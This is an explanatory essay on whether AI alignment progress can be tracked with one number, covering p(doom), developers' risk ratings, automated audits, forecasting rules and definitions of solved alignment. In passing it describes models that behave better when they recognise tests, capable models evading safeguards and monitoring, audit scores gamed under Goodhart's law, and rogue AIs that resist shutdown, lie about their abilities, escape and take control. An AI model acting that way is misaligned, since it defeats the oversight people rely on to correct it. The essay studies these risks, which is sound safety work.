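# Measuring progress on AI alignment with a single number

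## The question and the numbers proposed for it

An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its developers or users intend, and research toward this goal is also called alignment. Researchers care about alignment largely because a very capable system with the wrong aims could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as humans at most intellectual work. Apart Research, an AI safety group, complained in *Safety timelines* (2022) that hardly anyone forecasts when researchers will solve alignment.

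The post recounts a meeting of fourteen people in London that summer. They drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard, and the result came close to the estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts. Then they tried to forecast when someone would solve alignment. Very few of them had worked on that question, and those who drew anything ended up at 2037, fifteen years away. Apart turned this guess into a rough probability that the solution would come before AGI, but its larger point was that almost nobody had tried to measure how much work remained. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, gives the answer "Very likely not" to the same question of whether the work will finish in time.

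The public most often hears a different number, p(doom), which is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The exact event, period and conditions vary with the speaker. L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, follows the New York Times in tracing the term to a Boston programmer in 2009, and credits the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with spreading it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about p(doom) multiplied after the company's researchers spoke out, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream".

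### Why people want one number

Apart gave several reasons for measuring progress. The most important is that if AI systems gain abilities faster than researchers learn to control them, the danger grows even when safety research does well by its own standards. Comparing a measure of safety with a measure of capability would show which is advancing faster. Apart hoped that such a safety measure would support arguments about when to deploy a system and when to stop.

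Companies now face that choice in practice. Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, for its next models from November 2026 to January 2027, as HuffPost Greece reported in *Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. The company wanted better protection for its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and higher alignment standards before training began, and it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Someone will have to decide what counts as satisfactory progress, and a trusted number would make that decision easier to defend and for outsiders to check.

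Apart wanted an estimate of effect per dollar so that funders could compare safety projects. It also pointed to the record of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare their systems. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, steered years of work on image recognition, and the CASP contest did something similar for the prediction of protein structures. Apart hoped for the same in safety, "with caveats". It also hoped that visible wins would make the field more attractive and give people grounds for hope. This last use conflicts with the others, because people who use the number to recruit and encourage will be disappointed whenever it falls, even if the fall is accurate.

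Harford says people trade predictions as small talk, to attract attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to make a better decision. Even an accurate forecast can fail to improve a decision. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, without asking what kind of machine would supply it. Their forecast could have been exactly right even if laptops and game consoles, rather than mainframes, met that demand.

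### Three families of numbers

The figures on offer fall into three families, which differ in what they describe.

Risk numbers describe the chance or size of a catastrophe. Some, like p(doom), are beliefs, and others are calculated by breaking the path to catastrophe into steps. Apart collected two dozen published estimates of p(doom), ranging from 0.00002% to 90%. Most were conditional on AGI being built. AI companies also rate the risk from their own models, usually in words such as "low". These ratings cover a much narrower range of risks than p(doom). Anthropic's covers the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation will tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and so make later disasters more likely. The companies base their ratings on a good deal of testing, but the final step is a judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of one of Anthropic's releases,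 Zvi Mowshowitz calls the ratings "a function of vibes", but adds that most of the resulting decisions are good.

Alignment scores describe how a particular model behaves on a set of tests. The main example is the score from automated auditing, which Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, explains in *Alignment is not solved*. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario, such as one where the tested model works as a shopping assistant on the dark web or faces a shutdown it can prevent only by harming people. The auditing model then tries to get the tested model to behave badly, and a third model grades the whole exchange. Leike calls the method "very imperfect" but the best alignment metric to date.

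Research measures describe how well a method works, whichever product it may end up in. Leike's example is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It belongs to experiments on a problem that will matter more as models improve, namely how to train a system when its supervisors cannot reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers compare a model that learned under weak supervision with one that learned from correct answers, and ask how much of the difference a new method closes:

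PGR = (score with the new method − score under weak supervision) ÷ (score with correct answers − score under weak supervision)

Suppose a model scores 60% when trained with weak supervision and 80% when trained on correct answers. A method that raises its score to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 75%. The researchers can calculate this only because they have the correct answers and withhold them from the method. For questions that nobody can answer, they can't measure the upper score and so can't calculate a PGR.

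### How one number improves while another worsens

Anthropic's documents from 2026 show that the three families are not rough versions of one quantity, so a good result in one does not guarantee good results in the others.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, and rated the overall risk from it as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model's system card, which reports Anthropic's tests of it, is quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* as saying that Mythos Preview was by a significant margin the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, yet probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

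The two statements are consistent because the company separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely such an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Better alignment lowers only the first likelihood. Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessors, particularly at software engineering and cybersecurity, which made it better at getting around restrictions, and people gave it more autonomy.

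Suppose an older model carries out a million tasks, attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000, and gets past the safeguards in one attempt out of 100. It makes 100 harmful attempts, and one succeeds. Its successor misbehaves half as often, in one task out of 20,000, but people trust it with two million tasks, and because it is more capable, four attempts in 100 get past the safeguards. It also makes 100 harmful attempts, but four succeed. The alignment score has improved by half while the harm has quadrupled. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz sees this as the general trend, with alignment techniques improving but capabilities improving faster, so that the risk rises.

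The audit results and the risk rating diverged again over the summer, for a different reason. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), dated 24 July, reported the company's best result so far on its automated audit and a "very low" alignment risk, the rating Anthropic had also given Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), dated 1 September, reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on the audit than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, the model it replaced. Even so, Anthropic now rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The rating was still "low" three weeks later in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026).

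Research measures can stay flat while the other two change. Leike reports that Anthropic's models became much more aligned on automated audits within six months of 2025. That same year, his colleagues made little progress in applying scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them, to hard tasks without clear right answers. The audit chart does not show how little progress they made, though Leike regards overseeing such tasks as part of the problem that researchers must solve before anyone can safely build superintelligence.

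### Five tests for a number

A number for tracking progress towards safe AI needs to measure a defined event or property, and to measure it validly. It also needs to respond to real progress, be comparable over time, and be resistant to being optimised.

Forecasters already know that a prediction needs a defined event. Harford recalls that Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert predictions, proposed tying the forecast to something objective, setting a deadline and waiting. People usually give p(doom) without such terms. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on Don't use p(doom)* notes that it may refer to AI taking control, to human extinction from any cause, to extinction through an AI takeover, or to the loss of all future value, and expects the probabilities to differ a good deal. The conditions attached to an estimate matter as much. Apart's list has two entries for the researcher Rohin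 Shah, 20% if someone launches AGI in 2030 and 10% if its developers train it by debate, a proposed alignment method. Even when a forecast has a deadline, others may misreport it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later gives his estimate as the chance of destruction by 2030, which cuts the period by more than half.

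Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after, and a well-defined number can lack it. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt language models into false answers, has a clear scoring rule, yet Apart saw several problems with using it as a measure of safety. Truthful answers to quiz questions reveal little about what a model does with access to a company's servers. Audits come closer to measuring such behavior, but a model may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which can make it behave better than it would in real use. For Claude Opus 4.5, Leike's team found and removed a set of training data that had caused much of this awareness, and the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike concludes that evaluation awareness has a fairly minor effect on his company's scores. This is a developer's best guess about its own models,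 and he does not extend it to other developers' models.

A useful number should also rise or fall with the danger, and stay the same when only moods or luck have changed. One commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* objects that people quote p(doom) as if it were a constant of nature, when it ought to depend on what humanity does about the risk. Giving separate estimates for different levels of effort meets this objection. Apart's list, for example, has Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, at 10% for doom from one narrow kind of misalignment if nobody works on safety, and at 5% if 20,000 people do. The effect of luck is harder to remove. Mowshowitz complains that people lower their estimate of the risk with every year that passes without a disaster, even though the risk may be rising. A rating can also rise when the danger has not. Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to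 "low" when it became less certain, and the danger itself may have been just as great in July.

Measurements taken at different times aren't comparable if the measure changed between them. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that can automate AI research, and the company reworded it before reporting that Claude Opus 4.8 fell short. Anthropic called the new wording a clarification. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* treats it as a higher threshold, and points out that a model that falls short of it might have met the old one. Improving a test also makes results harder to compare. Anthropic reports that its alignment assessment improved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but a better test can find more faults in a newer model even if that model has fewer than the older one.

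The fifth test is resistance to being optimised, meaning whether the number still tracks its object once people act on it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its object once it becomes a target, because people or machines find ways to improve the measure that do nothing for the object. Audit scores are already exposed to this, because Anthropic uses them to decide which fixes to make and then to judge the results. For now, researchers can read the transcripts and notice when a better score doesn't reflect better alignment. Leike expects that check to weaken once models do things that people cannot follow, and compares the work that would remain to "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Hill-climbing means trying small changes and keeping those that raise the score. The pressure on p(doom) is social. According to *Stop talking about p(doom)*,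 many people who worry about AI have begun to quote a high figure to show that they belong to the group, and a figure chosen for that purpose carries little information about the risk.

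## What one number can and cannot say about a risk

A risk number could pass all five tests and still leave out much of what a decision-maker needs to know. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, explained why, taking most of their examples from nuclear power. They break the question "What is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would the consequences be? An analyst who answers these ends up with a list. Each line is a triplet made up of a scenario (s), its probability (p) and the damage it would do (x), and the risk, R, is the whole list:

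R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

### From a list to a curve

The table below shows such a list for AI over one decade. The figures are invented, on the assumption that at most one of the three scenarios happens.

| Scenario | Probability | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents disable a region's hospitals | 10% | 1,000 | 11.1% |
| Someone uses AI to start a pandemic | 1% | 10 million | 1.1% |
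| AI causes human extinction | 0.1% | 8 billion | 0.1% |

The last column is a running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Kaplan and Garrick plot these totals against the damage, which gives a staircase that descends as the damage grows. With finer scenarios, the staircase approaches a smooth line, which they call the risk curve.

If p(doom) means the probability of extinction, it is the height of this curve at its far end, here 0.1%. The other common summary is the expected loss, the sum of each probability multiplied by its damage. Here that is about 8.1 million deaths, which equals the area under the staircase. Almost 99% of it comes from the extinction row. A project that ruled out the pandemic would remove a 1% chance of ten million deaths, but it would reduce the expected loss by only about 1.2% and leave p(doom) unchanged.

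Kaplan and Garrick define risk as probability and consequence. They object to the usual "probability times consequence" because multiplying equates a rare, enormous disaster with a likely, smaller one. Compare a gamble with a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people to a disaster that is certain to kill 80 million. The expected loss is 80 million deaths in both cases. After the certain disaster, 99 people in 100 are still alive and can rebuild. The gamble will probably kill nobody, but if it goes wrong, nobody is left to rebuild and there are no later generations. Governments would prepare for the certain disaster with hospitals and food stocks, whereas the only useful response to the gamble is prevention. P(doom) distinguishes the two cases, because it is 1% for the gamble and zero for the certain disaster, but it would also be zero if everyone were perfectly safe.

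Someone who has to choose between options still needs to rank them, and curves do not always provide a ranking. If the curves for two designs cross, one design is more likely to cause small accidents and the other is more likely to cause large ones, so neither is simply riskier. Kaplan and Garrick accept that an analyst can force a ranking by assigning a value to each level of damage and averaging, but they warn of "a great loss of information". They would rather show the buyer both sets of curves and ask whether the preferred design is worth its extra price. That works for one buyer comparing two designs, but a funder with a hundred research proposals will have to average somehow. Single-number definitions of risk also remain respectable. Aven (2010) lists expected loss and expected disutility (loss weighted by how much people mind it) alongside the triplets, and TU Delft's *Definition of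 Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the expected value before the more general version. But the weights depend on people's values, so two people who agree on every row of the table can get different totals.

Kaplan and Garrick also would not use a total to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They argue that people accept a risk to get some benefit, and should refuse even a small risk if they can get the same benefit more safely. A company that promised to build a system as soon as p(doom) fell below 1% would be ignoring both the system's benefits and the alternatives to it.

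The list of scenarios is also never complete. Critics had made this point against the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear plants. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a row for "other" scenarios, meaning everything that nobody has thought of, and TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* still teaches this approach. Kaplan and Garrick estimate the row's probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, using the fact that no such accident has happened in all the years that similar plants have run. A record of safe operation is weaker evidence about AI than about reactors, because a reactor will be much the same next year, while a new generation of AI models can do things that its predecessors could not. The "other" row may well hold much of the risk from AI, and its probability will be mostly a matter of judgement.

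People who see a risk curve tend to ask how sure the analyst is of it, so Kaplan and Garrick then distinguish a frequency, which is how often something happens over many trials, from a probability, which is a degree of belief. If we could take the same course of action many thousands of times and count how often each scenario occurred, we would get one exact curve. Since nobody has run this experiment, the analyst assigns probabilities to many possible curves, and the risk becomes the whole family of them. Aven (2010) applies frequencies only where similar situations can recur, and treats the probabilities of unique events purely as degrees of belief. The arrival of AGI is a unique event, so for AI the imagined repetitions are only an aid to thought.

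A single p(doom) hides the reasons behind it. One person may say 10% because they think catastrophe is largely a matter of luck and would happen about one time in ten, whatever researchers discover. Another may say 10% because they think alignment is probably easy but has a one-in-ten chance of being practically impossible. Research that reveals how hard alignment is would be very useful to the second person but of little use to the first.

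### Percentage points or bits

Anyone who measures a risk with a single probability must also choose a scale for changes in it, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two projects. In his essay "Death With Dignity", published on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress in log odds of survival, in units he called dignity points. He thought humanity's chances of surviving AI were so poor that percentages no longer showed whether a piece of work helped. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply that keeps his goal but rejects his name for it, quotes his complaint that doubling the chances "will only take them from 0% to 0%". Readers may doubt he was serious because the essay appeared on April Fools' Day, but according to the reply, he had said almost all of it on other days.

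The odds of survival are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of not surviving. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, and in base 2 the unit is the bit:

log odds = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

Each extra bit doubles the odds of survival. Raising the probability of survival from 1% to 2% takes the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, which slightly more than doubles them. Raising it from 50% to 60% takes the odds from 1:1 to 3:2, which multiplies them by 1.5.

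| Chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| From 50% to 60% | 10 | 0.58 |
| From 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.01 |

A graph of probability against log odds is an S-shaped logistic curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest at 50%. One extra bit of log odds raises a probability of 1% to about 2%, but 50% to 67%.

If a forecaster has one fixed starting point and the projects' results are certain, the projects rank the same in bits as in percentage points. The rankings can differ when the starting point is uncertain. Suppose a funder thinks alignment is equally likely to be very hard, with a 1% chance of survival, or moderately hard, with a 50% chance. The overall chance of survival is then 25.5%. One project would help only if alignment is very hard, raising the chance from 1% to 2%. A second would help only if it is moderately hard,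 raising the chance from 50% to 60%. Averaged over the two cases, the first project adds more bits (0.51 against 0.29), but it raises the overall chance of survival to only 26%, while the second raises it to 30.5%.

The main objection to log odds as a goal is that, if what matters is whether humanity survives, a project's value depends on how much it raises the probability of survival. A funder who maximised average bits would give up 4.5 percentage points of that probability. The same funder would also refuse free information about which situation held. At a 25.5% chance of survival, the log odds are about −1.5. Finding out which situation held would change the log odds to either −6.6 or 0, for an average of −3.3. The expected score would get worse, although the information would do no harm and might show where to spend the money.

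Bits are better suited to describing contributions, because people with very different views of the danger can agree on them. Suppose a pessimist puts survival at 5% and an optimist at 80%, and both think a new method doubles the odds of survival. The pessimist moves to 9.5% and the optimist to 89%. The method has removed about a twentieth of the danger by the pessimist's estimate and more than two fifths by the optimist's. If they used percentages, they would seem to disagree about the method, when they disagree only about how bad things were before.

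A pessimist and an optimist can agree on how many bits a piece of evidence provides, even though they start with different odds. Bayes' theorem multiplies each person's old odds by a ratio that depends only on how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other does. For them to agree on how many bits a project adds by changing the world, they need an extra assumption. Suppose survival requires the quality of alignment research to pass some threshold, and forecasters are unsure where that threshold lies. If their uncertainty follows a logistic distribution with the same spread, each unit of quality adds the same number of bits for everyone. If it has some other shape, the pessimist and the optimist can assign different numbers of bits to the same work.

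Counting in bits also gives equal credit to early and late work. Ten projects worth one bit each would together raise survival from 1% to 91%. Measured in percentage points, the first project adds 1 and the seventh adds 17, but the seventh would also have added only 1 if it had come first. Someone who looked only at percentage points might have cancelled the programme after its first success. This argument depends on the later projects happening, because without them the first project adds only one percentage point.

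One commenter on *Don't die with dignity* gives a more psychological reason. When every plan seems to leave survival at about 0%, people may still be able to tell which plan is more dignified, and the commenter thinks they detect this more reliably than small changes in the odds. The commenter calls this guess about human judgement the crux. People who don't share Yudkowsky's pessimism have less need to think in terms of dignity. *Success without dignity* argues that "we aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve" and that extra effort is especially valuable now. Between survival probabilities of 40% and 60%, small gains in bits convert into percentage points at an almost constant rate, so ranking projects by bits or by percentage points would give nearly the same order.

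People can use bits to compare contributions and percentage points to decide what to fund, as long as they don't confuse the two. Both scales leave out the rest of the risk curve, so the log odds of survival omit the 80 million deaths just as p(doom) does.

### Why a rational forecast does not drift

A risk also depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick recall that someone put a rattlesnake in a Los Angeles man's mailbox. The man would have said it was safe to reach inside, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. A p(doom) likewise depends on what a person knows. A rational person changes it only on learning something, so a change does not by itself show that alignment has progressed.

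Suppose a forecaster's p(doom) is 30%. She thinks researchers have an 80% chance of reaching a certain milestone this year, and that success would lower her estimate to 25%. She is then committed to a figure for failure as well. Picture a hundred possible worlds, of which 30 end in catastrophe. The researchers succeed in 80 of them, and a quarter of those, or 20 worlds, end badly anyway. The other ten catastrophes must fall among the 20 worlds where the researchers fail, so failure has to raise her estimate to 50%:

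30% = (80% × 25%) + (20% × 50%)

If she insisted that failure would leave her at 30%, her present figure would be too high and should be 26%, because she already thinks good news is likely. In general, a forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. This principle is also called the law of total expectation, according to *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a page on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

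People often break this rule. In a May 2023 essay, the researcher Joe Carlsmith described how many people become much more worried whenever a company releases a better model, although they could have predicted that models would improve. He had noticed this in himself too, and thought his gut feeling had not caught up with what he already believed. Anyone who expects next year's model to make them more worried should be more worried now. Carlsmith also uses the rule to show that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. For example, someone who puts the probability of AI doom at 1% should think there is at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 2%.

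The rule concerns the average, so the direction of the next change can still be predictable. Carlsmith points out that people who think doom is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried, because they expect the evidence to show that they were right. The opposite can happen when a small risk depends on something likely. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds AGI by a certain date, a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do, and none if they don't, so p(doom) is 8%. The most likely next change is a rise to 10%, which would mean that AGI had arrived, not that alignment had become harder. On average, the 20% chance of a fall to zero balances this rise.

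A risk estimate can also fall steadily without anyone doing anything to reduce the risk. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. If he has an even chance of making one in each of the last three weeks, his chance of winning starts at one in eight and doubles with every week that passes without one. If he makes no gaffe, observers see a steady climb, although each week the chance was equally likely to fall to zero. Similarly, suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe before a fixed date ten years away, and thinks each year is equally dangerous. After five years without a catastrophe, her estimate should be down to about 10.6% because half the time has passed, even if there has been no safety research.

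The economists Augenblick and Rabin turned the rule into a test that people can apply without seeing the forecaster's evidence. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero once the answer is known, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the milestone example, success would move the estimate by 5 percentage points and failure by 20, so the expected movement is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20² = 0.01. Her uncertainty is 0.21 now and will be 0.20 on average afterwards, so the expected fall is also 0.01.

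From when a question is asked until it is settled, a rational forecaster's expected movement equals her uncertainty at the start. If she begins at 30% and always revises by ten points, she should need 21 revisions on average to reach the answer. Someone who has made fifty such revisions and is no surer than before has moved more than twice as much as a rational forecaster would on average.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who changed their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on Betfair, a large betting market, nearly passed the test once the economists had removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. The excess may be larger for p(doom), since the geopolitical forecasters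 could find out whether they had been right. Excess movement would be hard to prove for any one person, because Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test on data with a total movement below 3, equivalent to 300 ten-point changes. A forecaster can also pass the test and still be badly wrong about the danger.

### Surprise and work done

If a rational forecast already includes the progress that the forecaster expects, a change in p(doom) records how far events differed from expectation. It does not record how much work people did. The milestone example shows how large the difference can be. Keep the risk at 25% after success and 50% after failure, and vary only how likely success seemed beforehand:

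| Chance of success seen beforehand | p(doom) before | p(doom) after success | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | 25% | 22.5 |
| 80% | 30% | 25% | 5 |
| 99% | 25.25% | 25% | 0.25 |

The researchers do the same work in every row and leave the world in the same state. Yet a team that succeeds when success was unlikely appears to have achieved ninety times as much as a team everyone expected to succeed. As a field became more dependable, its successes would move p(doom) less and less, while its occasional failures would move it a great deal.

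P(doom) also changes at the wrong times to be a good measure of progress. If a government unexpectedly announced a large and credible programme of safety research, p(doom) should fall on the day of the announcement, before anyone had done the research. If researchers then did everything the government had promised over the following years, the number would hardly move. If they did a great deal of good work but less than people had expected, it would rise.

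A measure of progress has to be able to rise when everyone expects it to. The number of floors built in a tower rises each week as planned. The builder's estimate of the chance of finishing on time does not rise in the same way, because it already takes the plan into account. Alignment needs a record like the floor count, listing results that researchers have achieved and others can check, with the conditions for each result fixed before the work starts. It also needs an estimate of how much is left and, as Apart argued, a comparison with the pace of AI capabilities.

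Forecasts can help decide which results belong on the list. In every row of the table above, p(doom) is 25 percentage points lower after success than after failure. That gap doesn't depend on how likely success was, so it is a better guide to the milestone's importance than the change in p(doom) after the announcement. But it can exaggerate what the work achieved. Researchers are more likely to succeed if alignment is easy, and in that case the danger was lower all along. Part of the gap may therefore come from evidence that alignment is easy, and only the rest from the new method reducing the risk.

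To isolate the effect of alignment work, a forecaster has to estimate the risk with and without it, assuming that the problem is equally hard in both cases. Christiano's two estimates, with and without a large safety effort, come close to this. The difference can stay the same for years while the work continues to help, and it can grow even when unexpectedly fast AI progress raises p(doom). It is still an opinion about a world that nobody will observe, so it cannot replace a record of results.

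Measuring progress on alignment with a single number requires an agreed end point. Six finished floors are most of an eight-storey building but only a small part of a skyscraper, and alignment researchers have not agreed on how large their task is.

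## Definitions of solved alignment and of a safe state

Solved alignment and a safe world are different end points, though people often treat them as the same. Alignment is solved when researchers know how to build AI systems that try to do what people intend. The world is safe when catastrophe is unlikely, whatever the reason. If one company solved alignment, the world could still be unsafe because a careless rival built a misaligned system. If no one ever built superintelligence (AI far better than any human expert at almost every mental task), the world would be safe from it even with alignment unsolved. Anyone who designs a measure of progress has to choose which end point it should track.

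### A probability to reach

The simplest way to define solved alignment is with a probability. Apart proposed asking 15 recognised experts in AI safety to estimate how likely any proposed solution was to make transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) increase human flourishing, if developers released it within the next five years. The solution would pass if the average estimate exceeded a threshold, for which Apart suggested 75%, 85% or 95%.

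Averaging the experts' scores can hide an important disagreement. If twelve experts say 98% and three say 35%, the average is 85.4% and the proposal clears the middle bar, although the three may have found a flaw that the others missed. The experts would also assume that no hostile person interferes, so a proposal could pass even if it made AI easier to misuse. Apart set a deadline for the release but no period over which people have to flourish, so two experts who agree that a system would enrich everyone for a decade and then push them aside could still give it very different scores.

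Yudkowsky set a much lower bar in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people if it carried out one "pivotal" task, meaning one that stops anybody else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He thought almost all the difficulty lay in building an AGI that is less than nearly certain to kill everyone, and that whoever managed this could get the chance below 5% with only slightly more effort. So his bar marks the point where the hard part of the research is over. He was not calling such odds acceptable in ordinary terms, and the bar would be a poor rule for deciding what to release.

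Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science and co-author of a standard AI textbook, asks for far more. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports his view, from December 2025, that companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors or asteroid strikes. The level of risk this implies depends on the current risk. If the risk is now 10%, a system a million times safer carries a risk of one in ten million. Transformer also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of extinction from AI to between 5% and 8% in January 2026. Starting from 5%, the same improvement would bring the risk to one in 20 million. Yet 5% is already well below the risk Yudkowsky's bar allows, even allowing for the fact that he was describing a single system and a billion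 deaths.

Testing alone could not confirm that a system had met Russell's standard. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in ten million trials, a tester needs about 30 million trials without a failure, and nobody can run even one trial where the failure would be extinction. Engineers who claim such small probabilities for reactors calculate them from the failure rates of parts, but AI models have no parts with known failure rates. Kaplan and Garrick's objection to any fixed level of acceptable risk also applies to the comparison with asteroids. Asteroids bring no benefits and nobody chooses to have them, so the risk people tolerate from them is weak evidence of how much they should accept from a technology they could decline or delay.

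### A list of conditions

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* describes what has to be true for the problem to be solved, but not how probable it has to be. He starts from two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, and Benefits means gaining access to the main good things superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases. He sees the core of the problem as a conflict between the two, because pursuing the benefits can make people less safe.

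He says an AI goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or escaping from the computers it runs on. Humanity loses control, in his definition, when so many AIs go rogue, and people and well-behaved AIs fail so badly to correct them, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. The rogue AIs don't have to work together for this to happen, just as humans came to dominate other species without any one group planning it.

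To solve the alignment problem, people must achieve both goals and meet two further conditions. They must build superintelligent agents, which he calls Creation, and they must become able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely, which he calls Elicitation. An ability counts as drawn out if the AI performs as well as it would when trying its hardest to do the task in the way people want. These conditions separate a solution from other ways of escaping disaster:

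| Outcome | Do humans avoid a loss of control? | Do they build superintelligent agents? | Can they safely use the agents' main abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Avoided | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| Handled | Yes | Yes | No, or only for a few tasks |
| Solved | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People who avoid or merely handle the problem might still get the benefits by other means, such as narrower AI systems or enhanced human brains. Carlsmith calls safety with the benefits "victory" and safety without them "costly non-failure". He prefers victory but would settle for costly non-failure. The world is in the "avoided" row, so a measure that only recorded whether humans were still in control would have shown complete success in every year so far, including years when nobody did alignment research.

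Carlsmith's definition does not require the AI to have particular motives, so a superintelligence that behaves well partly because it has no good opportunity to misbehave can count as a success. It also requires only access to the benefits. A government that could use its AI to cure cancer but chose to oppress people with it would not fail his test. Neither would a cult that built an AI to destroy the world and succeeded, because the AI would be doing what its designers intended.

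He also considers five stricter standards and declines to require any of them:

- Safety at all scales: people can go on to build the most powerful agents possible and still use them safely.
- Fully competitive safety: they can do this as fast as the most reckless competitor, so that safety costs almost nothing in time or money.
- Permanent safety: no loss of control ever happens.
- Near-term safety: none happens for the first few decades after superintelligence arrives.
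- Complete alignment: the AI fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection.

The argument for complete alignment is that nobody will be able to restrain or correct a superintelligence that pursues long-term goals, so any error in those goals will eventually ruin everything. Carlsmith doubts several steps of this argument. He thinks that limits on an AI's options, rules such as "don't lie" and the ability to shut it down may help, and he questions whether human values are so fragile that a slightly wrong starting point leads to a worthless future. Someone who accepts the argument will count almost none of today's work as progress towards a solution, while someone who shares Carlsmith's doubts can count a good deal of it.

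His reason for not requiring safety at all scales is more practical. People who had solved the problem in his sense would have superintelligent AIs to help with the next generation, and if those AIs could not find a safe way to go further, humans working alone would not have found one either. He accepts that, by his definition, a company could solve alignment too late, after a rogue AI had already escaped from somewhere else.

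The list has two weaknesses as an end point for a progress measure. Each condition is either met or not, so the list does not show whether the work is a tenth or nine tenths done. And nobody can check Creation and Elicitation until a superintelligence exists, and by then a wrong answer may be fatal.

### A researcher that people can trust

Leike proposes an earlier target in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He argues that his team needs to build a model that is as good as its members at alignment research, and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, but doesn't need to align superintelligence directly. Humans could still read and understand the model's work because it would be in their own field. If humans can work out how to align superintelligence, an equally capable model should be able to as well, and many copies could work on it at once.

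Part of this target is easy to observe. Leike says that during 2025 Claude went from writing some of his team's research code to writing nearly all of it, and took over most of the transcript reading. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the models have passed the team's brainstorming interview for job applicants. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike expects research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, to be the hardest part to automate. He suggests that models could make up for weak taste by trying many ideas, filtering the results and repeating the most interesting experiments.

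These observations concern ability, but the target also requires trust. Leike's improving audit scores give some reason for trust, but a model can behave well in an audit and still judge poorly which safety method will work on its successors. His argument also depends on humans being able to solve the problem. If it is too hard for them, a human-level researcher could fully meet his target without bringing a solution any closer, though people might learn sooner that the problem is too hard.

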